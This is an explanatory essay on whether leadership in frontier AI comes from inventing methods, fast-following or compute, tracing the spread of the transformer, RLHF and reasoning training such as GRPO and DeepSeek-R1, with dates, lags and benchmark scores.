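# Does frontier AI leadership come from breakthroughs or from fast-follower engineering?

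## The question, its terms and the possible answers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, programs that produce text and code piece by piece and increasingly operate other software. Only a few companies build them. As of December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download.

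Observers disagree about why these companies lead. Some credit the invention of key methods, others credit adopting others' methods quickly and skillfully, and many think both matter less than the amount of computing hardware a company can use. The disagreement matters for policy because the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the case for those restrictions depends partly on how much chips contribute to a company's lead.

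### How companies build a frontier model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. The first and usually longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The developer gathers trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. This lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts.

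A pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Reasoning training uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises with known solutions or programs that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, training reinforces the successful ones, and the model learns to work at length before it answers. Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

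All of this consumes training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens it reads. With 37 billion parameters per token and 15 trillion tokens, the total comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which takes thousands of specialised chips several weeks or months. Laboratories need compute for other things too, above all for trial runs and for serving customers. Their research staff choose the design and the data, and decide which ideas deserve a trial at full size.

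The compute-equivalent gain of an improved method is the compute the older method used divided by the compute the new one needs to match its result. If the old method took 10²⁵ operations and the new one takes a quarter of that, the gain is four. Some improvements give the same gain whatever the size of the training run. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement grows with the size of the run, so these improvements help large laboratories much more than small ones.

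### What counts as leading

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any AI model has reached by a given date, and the company whose model sets it is the leader in capability. The originator of a method is the laboratory that first demonstrates that it works. A fast follower adopts the method soon after that and competes by building and scaling it well. A company can be an originator one year and a fast follower the next. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a follower matching it.

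Capability has no natural unit, so analysts combine results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), revised in October 2026, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. 60% of the index uses private test sets or held-out answers, which are hard for developers to train for.

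By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60, based on the scores in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Moonshot.

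These ranks are uncertain, partly because results depend on which tests are used. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. When Artificial Analysis changed its mix of tests in October, the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Ranks also change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

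Public rankings also leave out the strongest models, because the leading laboratories have not released some of them. Anthropic, for example, gave only selected American technology firms access to its Mythos model. If a laboratory keeps a model to itself for months and a rival releases an equal one as soon as it is ready, the gap between their release dates understates the rival's lag.

Leading in capability is different from leading in users or revenue. In Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China who now runs the Beijing AI company 01.AI, compares the likely outcome to the smartphone market. Apple may earn more profit than all Android phone makers combined, but Android has far more users. Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones, so Lee expects open models to attract more users and closed ones to earn higher profit margins.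 Either could happen without a change in who has the most capable model.

Companies and countries also need separate treatment. If OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, the leading company changes but the leading country stays the same. Methods may spread quickly among laboratories whose staff live in the same city and change jobs often, but slowly across a border. Export controls also apply to countries. Even if no company keeps a lead for long, a country might.

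### Breakthroughs, following or compute

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has argued for the importance of breakthroughs from the position of a follower. In a July 2024 interview, available in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he was asked what the company was betting on, given that technical leadership in large models rarely lasts. He replied that although people often put China one or two years behind, "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". Unless that changed, he said, China would always be a follower. He estimated that China's best laboratories needed four times the compute for the same result, twice as much because of weaker model designs and training methods, and twice again because they got less out of their data.

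Liang did not think that any single invention protects its inventor for long. He said in the same interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI's could not stop others from catching up. He thought the lasting advantage was a team that has learned how to innovate. This position is subtler than "whoever invents first stays ahead" and harder to test, because it allows rivals to copy every method within months while the same few laboratories stay in front by producing the next one. He also did not treat ideas as sufficient. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

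Kai-Fu Lee gave the opposite answer in 2018, when he told a conference that the world was in a race over "who can implement faster and better not who can invent better" (Fortune, 2018). In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he argued that many practitioners already knew the important algorithms, so their discoverers had lost their advantage and speed, execution, capital and data would decide the race. He thought China had an edge in all four.

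Lee was talking mainly about applications, though, before large language models dominated the field. By his own account, one of his premises has since failed. China's advantage in user data counted for less with language models because they learned largely from the public internet, where the English material was especially good. In 2026 he told Capgemini that Chinese companies were six to nine months behind their American counterparts, on less than a tenth of the training budget, and that the great majority of them were not trying to beat Anthropic or OpenAI. If his figures are right, following has been a cheap way to get close to the frontier but has not yet produced a leader.

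Economists studied imitation long before AI, and their figures give Lee's view some support. Edwin Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Legally copying a product cost about 65% of what the original had cost to develop and took about 70% of the time. These ratios varied widely, and for about one product in seven imitation was no cheaper, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that no patent disclosed. Rivals had copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. In a separate survey of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and of the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. These findings rely on firms' own reports in older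 industries, so they suggest only roughly that AI secrets will leak quickly but still take time and money to use.

The third answer is compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference through efficiency, and concludes that they probably cannot. A new method closes the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, and most methods are open to both. Richer laboratories also read the poorer ones' papers, hire their researchers and can run more experiments. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would advance in that time. The essay allows that distillation may narrow the gap several-fold, and it does not rule out an upset after a very large breakthrough. It acknowledges that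 its evidence is limited. Researchers at MIT have tested the role of compute statistically.

An older theory explains why hardware might matter more than ideas. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever owns the other things needed to exploit it, especially those in fixed supply. He called these complementary assets. His example is the British firm EMI, which developed the CAT scanner and brought it to the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that General Electric could provide and EMI could not. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight, though its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

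Compute is such an asset, with two differences. First, AI chips can be used to train any model, and general-purpose equipment is normally easy to buy, so compute becomes a bottleneck only while chips are scarce or a government restricts their sale. Second, General Electric's service network helped to sell a finished machine, whereas compute is used to make the model. A company that owns compute can therefore gain capability as well as profit, which is more than Teece's theory claims.

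The three answers lead to different expectations:

| What decides | Lag after a new method | Changes of leader | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs | Long | Rare, and mostly after a new invention | Originators |
| Following | A few months | Frequent | Whoever builds best, often a company that invented little |
| Compute | Short for rivals with similar compute, long for those with far less | When the distribution of compute changes | Whoever can scale, whoever had the idea |

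Real cases will seldom fit only one row. Short lags combined with a stable group of leaders would fit the compute answer and Liang's version of the breakthrough answer equally well. The inventors and the owners of compute are also largely the same companies. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, the study of how performance grows with scale, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. The experiments that produce inventions need compute, and successful inventions attract the money to buy it. So when an inventor with a lot of hardware leads, we learn little about why. We can learn more from cases where invention and compute were separate, as when a laboratory published its invention and any company with enough chips could use it.

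## Published inventions: the transformer and learning from human feedback

In June 2017, two groups of researchers put papers online for anyone to read. Google's paper described the transformer, a new design for neural networks. The other, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind (a London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014), explained how to train a system from people's judgments of its behaviour, a method that became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Five years later, OpenAI combined the two methods in ChatGPT. The dates show which companies adopted the methods and how long they took to do so.

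### The transformer

Before 2017, most of the best translation programs were recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, so it cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. AI chips can do thousands of calculations at once, and working word by word leaves much of that capacity unused. Recurrent networks also have trouble relating distant words, because information about the earlier word can be lost at any step in between.

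Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and relied entirely on attention, which earlier systems had used as an addition to it. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens in the sentence, and each comparison gives a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and then takes the average of the values using those weights. The result is the token's new representation. In "the dog chased the ball until it got tired", a trained network can give "dog" a large weight when it updates "it". For all tokens at once, the calculation is

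Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The network runs several of these calculations side by side and stacks many layers of them. Within a layer no word has to wait for another, so during training a chip can process a whole passage at once. The cost is that every token meets every other token, and a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

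On a standard English-to-German test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than two points above the best earlier system. The smaller transformer scored 27.3, which also beat every earlier system, and took about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. The best earlier system took 23 times as many, but that system combined several models. A single model of the same type took about three times as many operations as the smaller transformer and scored two points lower.

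The larger of the two original transformer models trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, which many universities could have afforded, so the final experiment did not depend on Google's size. However, "Attention Is All You Need" credits one author with testing "countless model variants", and those earlier trials needed hardware too. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, so it favoured the laboratories with the most compute.

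### From translation to GPT-3

In June 2018, a year after the transformer paper, OpenAI released GPT-1, the first important language model from outside Google. It used the half of the transformer that generates text. OpenAI pretrained it to predict the next word in thousands of books, then adapted it to particular tasks. Google followed in October 2018 with BERT, which learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. BERT was good at classifying text and matching documents to queries, and within a year Google was using it in its search engine. Billions of people were therefore using a product that contained Google's invention three years before ChatGPT, though few would have noticed. BERT was poorly suited to writing, whereas GPT-type models could write at any length, and OpenAI kept enlarging them.

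GPT-2, in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. In January 2020 OpenAI's researchers published scaling laws, which showed that a model's loss falls predictably as its size, data and compute grow. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. The 6 × N × D rule gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which matches the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI reported. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.)

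GPT-3's design was close to GPT-2's. OpenAI's main change was to make the model more than a hundred times larger, and most of the difficulty was in the engineering. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes, while the chips OpenAI used held 32 gigabytes at most. The engineers had to split the model across many chips and keep them all busy while the chips exchanged results. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies written in 2022, Ben Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million and the whole project, including trial runs, cost $49 million, with a core team of 25. His estimate for the whole project is very rough, with a range of $15 million to $130 million.

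OpenAI was a fast follower in adopting the transformer, but it originated the finding that a model trained only to predict text keeps improving with scale and, once it is large enough, can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Whether GPT-3 was a breakthrough or a triumph of engineering depends on whether scaling laws count as inventions or only architectures do. The dates alone cannot settle this, but they can show how quickly others matched GPT-3 once they knew it was possible.

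### How long others took to match GPT-3

Cottier started from a public database of AI systems, selected the language models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and added others that experts told him about. He studied nine models closely, including GPT-3, and interviewed or emailed about 30 people, about 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. Two of the nine proved clearly weaker than GPT-3, but he kept them because failed attempts are informative.

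DeepMind was the first to beat GPT-3, with Gopher, which it finished training in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, came 23 months after the original and scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks.

Both intervals, seven months for DeepMind and 23 for Meta, run from GPT-3's publication. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training the model in October 2019, so DeepMind finished its own about 14 months after OpenAI did. A long delay can also mean that a company started late. Cottier estimates that Meta took only 78 days from the start of its project to a trained model, including 33 days for the training run, so it was not trying to copy GPT-3 for most of the 23 months.

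In China, the server manufacturer Inspur trained its Yuan 1.0 model around July 2021 with slightly more compute than GPT-3, and Baidu had a comparable model by about September. Cottier thinks both were probably as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, but he infers this mainly from their training compute. If he is right, Chinese companies caught up 14 to 16 months after GPT-3 was published, later than DeepMind did but sooner than Meta did with its copy.

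Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle and engineering skill the second. He estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries for an average project of this kind. Compute and skill can partly replace each other. He thought a budget of about $2 million would have been enough only for the three to seven best laboratories, which could run their chips efficiently and avoid failed attempts, while about four people with two years' experience between them could have managed it with $10 million. By 2022 better chips and free software had made the work cheaper, and Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million.

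Withheld details mattered less. OpenAI published GPT-3's design and training settings but withheld the code, the data and the model. The volunteer group EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 but reached only 20 billion parameters. It depended on donated chips and could not get enough of them. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks, and that the lack of ready-made data delayed EleutherAI by another month. Cottier also estimates that publishing all the training settings saves a copier about 8% of the compute.

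Cottier's finding about compute follows partly from his definition. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" only if it used at least 10²³ operations, so his sample would have excluded a laboratory that matched GPT-3 with much less. In March 2022 DeepMind published better rules for balancing a model's size against its data, which by Cottier's calculation cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 by about two thirds, to near his threshold. This means that up to 2022, few models can have matched GPT-3 while falling below the threshold. The cost figures, which do not depend on the definition, also support the finding.

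### Why Google did not lead at first

Google had the transformer, the engineers and at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so neither invention nor compute explains why it fell behind. Its delay had two parts. For about three years after the transformer paper, it did not train anything like GPT-3. Then, from December 2020, its parent company Alphabet had DeepMind's Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, but released neither Gopher nor a chatbot based on it. Google's own PaLM, also clearly better than GPT-3, finished training around November 2021. Google still had no rival on the market when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023.

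Caution about products explains much of the second part. DeepMind published its Gopher paper in December 2021. Cottier estimates that it could have done so nine months earlier, but it waited partly because it wanted to delay wide access to such models. Google also had a profitable search business to protect, and its worries were reasonable. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advertisement for Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope. But caution cannot explain why Google trained no large model before 2020, since it could have trained one and kept it private.

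For those earlier years, the better explanation is that Google's managers did not believe in scale. Cottier found that, before GPT-3, both Google and DeepMind had the staff, data and chips for such a model and lacked only the belief that it would be useful. The two laboratories had the same owner but caught up at different speeds. DeepMind began to enlarge its language models soon after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and it passed GPT-3 within seven months of its publication. Google, which had paid less attention to scaling, took about 18 months. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" before OpenAI did, but that she was unsure it would have been a priority. This testimony comes from a few people who already knew that scaling had worked, but it fits well with the order in which the laboratories caught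 up.

The effect of organisation is harder to test. Until 2023 Alphabet's two laboratories ran separate language-model programmes and divided their hardware between them. Alphabet merged the laboratories in April 2023, and the new unit announced Gemini that December. This timing doesn't show whether the merger helped, because ChatGPT's success had already given Google's management strong reasons to spend more and hurry, which would have sped up the work even without a merger.

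Google's first Gemini models roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4, which was then nine months old. In March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of unnamed models. This was nearly eight years after the transformer paper, but little more than two years after ChatGPT. Google's compute had not made it the leader after it invented the transformer, but Google could recover because it still had its chips, its researchers and the income to pay for both. A small company that had invented the transformer and then hesitated for as long would probably not have caught up.

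### Learning from human feedback

The second paper of June 2017 was about goals, such as a good backflip or a helpful answer, that are hard to write down even though people recognise them easily. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program scores the system's behaviour with a formula called the reward function, and the system learns to raise its score, but no one has a formula for goals like these.

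Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare instead. A simulated robot tried things out, and a person watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each clip a number r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

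P(A over B) = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

If the two numbers are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A's is higher by one, it is about 73%. The robot then practised against the reward model, which could score any number of attempts, while people kept judging new clips to keep the model accurate. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time. The method was practical because people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

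The paper credits earlier researchers with the basic approach, in particular two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Its own contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks and on much harder tasks.

OpenAI then spent almost five years turning this into a method for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it to adjust the style of short texts and to write summaries. They found that 5,000 comparisons were enough for style, and collected 60,000 for summaries. The summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the original, which raters liked, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check.

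Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, mostly fixed problems in the process around the algorithm. They trained the raters carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and monitored how often raters and researchers agreed. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted too far from its starting point, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Little of this would have been obvious from the 2017 paper. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating human summaries. Some of the advantage came from the tuned models writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after the researchers corrected for length.

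### InstructGPT and the laboratories that followed

In March 2022 OpenAI applied the method to general requests. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, so it might answer a question with more questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI changed this in three steps, using judgments from about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote good answers to some of 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate such answers. Next, the contractors ranked several model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

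The result was InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 some worked examples. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

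RLHF seems to have made GPT-3's existing abilities much easier to use, which matters enormously for a product but less for the frontier of capability. The test measured which answers people liked, so it doesn't show that RLHF was worth a hundredfold increase in size. Most of the contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training judgments, although a second group that had supplied none gave similar results. The prompts came mainly from customers already using earlier versions of InstructGPT. RLHF also made the model worse at first on several academic benchmarks, and the researchers could only partly undo this loss by mixing in ordinary pretraining.

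OpenAI also knew what customers wanted from GPT-3 because it had been selling access to the model since 2020, an advantage that competitors could not get from its published papers. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, the results were slightly worse than when they trained it only to imitate their contractors, because the public tasks were too different from what customers wanted.

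Anthropic published its own RLHF assistant one month after InstructGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes models of up to 52 billion parameters, updated about once a week with new comparisons. RLHF lowered the benchmark scores of small models but raised those of larger ones on tasks given without examples, so in this respect large laboratories gained more. A month is too short for Anthropic to have started from OpenAI's paper. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both Anthropic's paper and the 2017 study.

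DeepMind helped invent RLHF in 2017, and in the same month that InstructGPT appeared, it used the method to train GopherCite, a version of Gopher that supports its answers with quotations. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists both models as early examples of RLHF. Bai and colleagues point out that Google's dialogue model LaMDA learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning. DeepMind had both RLHF and a larger model than GPT-3 before ChatGPT appeared, but OpenAI still released the first popular chatbot. *Just Say What You Want* (2024) describes RLHF as crucial to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

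Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) came out in July 2023, 16 months after InstructGPT. Meta trained five RLHF versions as new human comparisons arrived. The first four used a simpler technique, in which the model writes many answers and learns from the best-scoring one. Meta added full reinforcement learning only for the fifth. Two Chinese papers, Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) and the start-up Baichuan's *Baichuan 2* (2023), reported chat models trained with RLHF in September 2023. Other Chinese laboratories may have used it earlier without publishing, so China's delay after InstructGPT was at most 18 months.

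RLHF remained difficult to use after it was published. Baichuan had to run four networks together: the model in training, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a fourth that estimates how well an answer is going. *Just Say What You Want* notes that the usual algorithm is unstable and sensitive to its settings. As late as April 2024, *ChatGLM-RLHF* described fixes used in training the Chinese model ChatGLM, and it reports about 15% more wins in human comparisons than with imitation alone. Adopting RLHF did not bring developers level with the leaders. Alibaba's report places its specialised coding and mathematics models slightly behind the closed ones.

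### Dates and intervals

The table gives the months since each method's first paper in brackets.

| | Transformer | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| First paper | June 2017, Google | June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind |
| First important use by another laboratory | June 2018, OpenAI's GPT-1 (12) | April 2022, Anthropic's assistant (58) |
| First large-scale use | May 2020, GPT-3 (35) | March 2022, InstructGPT (57) |
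| First popular chatbot | November 2022, ChatGPT (65) | November 2022, ChatGPT (65) |
| Who led next | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Time others took after the first large-scale use | DeepMind 7 months, Google about 18, Meta 23 | DeepMind under 1 month, Anthropic 1, Meta 16, Alibaba and Baichuan 18 |

In both cases, more time passed between the first paper and its large-scale use than rivals then needed to follow. Rivals could read the papers for free throughout, but moved only after someone had spent the money and shown that the idea worked at scale. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor in speeding up its imitators, ahead of donated compute and free software. This supports the view that following is fast. It also suggests that OpenAI's lead came from making an expensive bet first, which is neither invention nor imitation in the usual sense.

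Two histories cannot support a much broader conclusion than that. Both are famous because they led to ChatGPT, and at that point they become a single case. Researchers published many other designs in 2017, including a Facebook translation network that also avoided recurrence and that the transformer soon displaced. A fair test of whether originators lead would also have to follow those methods, including the ones nobody adopted.

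The intervals also depend on what counts as first. If RLHF began with Akrour's work in 2012, it took about ten years to reach InstructGPT instead of five. If BERT in Google's search engine counts as the transformer's first product success, that success came after 28 months and from the company that invented the transformer. The dates also can't show what would have happened without publication. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had kept GPT-3 and its scaling laws to itself, someone else would have made the same discovery about six months later, but his range is one to 18 months.

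## A withheld invention: reasoning training

Papers described the transformer and RLHF years before anyone used them at scale. OpenAI's next important method was training models to reason at length before answering, but when it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it published no paper explaining how it had done this. Six other companies released reasoning models within six months. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design, yet DeepMind took seven months to surpass that model and Meta took 23 to replicate it. Secrecy therefore seems to have gained OpenAI very little time. Even so, OpenAI set most of the capability records of the next two years.

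### How reasoning training works

The best public description comes from DeepSeek, whose researchers explained their own version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had been through pretraining but no post-training, and repeated four steps:

1. Give the model a question with a checkable answer, and tell it to write out its reasoning first.
2. Let it make 16 separate attempts. The model picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
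3. Check each attempt with a program, which compares a mathematical answer with the known one or runs tests on a piece of code. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and there is a further reward for keeping to the required layout.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the successful attempts and less likely to write the failed ones.

DeepSeek trained the model on 32 questions at a time and updated it 10,400 times. The program judged only the model's answers, not its reasoning, and nobody showed the model how to reason. During training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. Its answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Presumably the attempts in which the model corrected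 its errors were more often right, so training made such corrections more frequent.

The algorithm that turns rewards into adjustments is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and three are correct. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets about −0.77. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. A single correct attempt out of eight would get +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. To keep the model stable, training also caps how far one update can shift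 the probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version.

If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant of GRPO that discards such questions. The method also needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, because training can only reinforce correct attempts that the model produces.

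The standard algorithm before GRPO was PPO, which OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate, partway through an answer, how good the finished answer will be. This takes a lot of memory, and the estimate is hard to make when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's average instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO made reasoning training easier and reduced the memory it needed, but it would probably have been possible without GRPO.

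DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. In that paper, GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but unremarkable gain. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and a trained reward model scored them. R1-Zero started from a far larger model, could write answers 32 times as long, and got its rewards from a program. DeepSeek therefore had the algorithm before o1 appeared, but had not yet shown how much it could do.

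### What OpenAI withheld and who followed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed the method in outline, saying that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to make good use of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. It reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. At first the public got only o1-preview, an early version that reached the 62nd percentile, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*.

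OpenAI also hid o1's chain of thought from users. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison highlighted two of OpenAI's reasons. It wanted the model to be free to reason about the company's rules without showing users text that broke them, and it wanted to keep a competitive advantage. Willison took the second to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train on o1's reasoning.

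The table shows what the other companies did. The scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which o1-preview scores 135.8 and the full o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7. Bracketed numbers are full months after o1-preview in the second column and after o1 in the last.

| Company | First comparable model | Earliest reasoning model with an ECI score | First model to score above o1 |
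|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 (2) | R1, January 2025: 139.7 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 (9) |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 (2) | Qwen3-235B, April 2025: 139.6 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 (7) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 (3) | Its January 2025 version: 136.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (3) |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5, January 2025 (4) | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025: 146.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 (10) |
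| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 (5) | Grok 3: 139.1 | Grok 4, July 2025 (6) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (5) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 141.8 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (5) |

The two Chinese companies that moved first released previews that were weaker than OpenAI's models. In DeepSeek's tests, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems, while OpenAI's small o1-mini solved 64%. Rivals took two to five months to get a reasoning model working, but most took considerably longer to match the full o1 across many benchmarks. The three American companies matched it in three to six months and the three Chinese ones in seven to ten. Some of the score differences are small compared with the uncertainty of the scores, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, may already have equalled o1.

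Release dates also leave out the time OpenAI had the method before announcing it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before the announcement, which would make the true lags longer. Epoch AI also reports hearing that Anthropic had reasoning training working about two weeks after the announcement. If this is right, Anthropic spent most of its five months on scaling and product work, but hearsay about one company is weak evidence.

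### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, along with its parameters and a paper. R1-Zero had reasoned well, but its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To fix this, the researchers first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. They had this model solve many problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. They then added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and trained the base model again on both sets. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek also used R1's outputs to train smaller models.

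The paper describes two approaches that failed. One rewarded each step of the reasoning, but the researchers found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. The other searched through possible continuations, as chess programs do, but there were too many of them. OpenAI had published work on rewarding individual steps in 2023, and many outsiders suspected that o1 relied on something similar. OpenAI's secrecy therefore probably led its rivals to waste some effort on approaches that didn't work.

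R1 matched o1 in mathematics, with 79.8% on the 2024 AIME against 79.2%. It was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and well behind on obscure facts (30% against 47%). On the 2025 AIME, held after DeepSeek had trained the model, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%. DeepSeek took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

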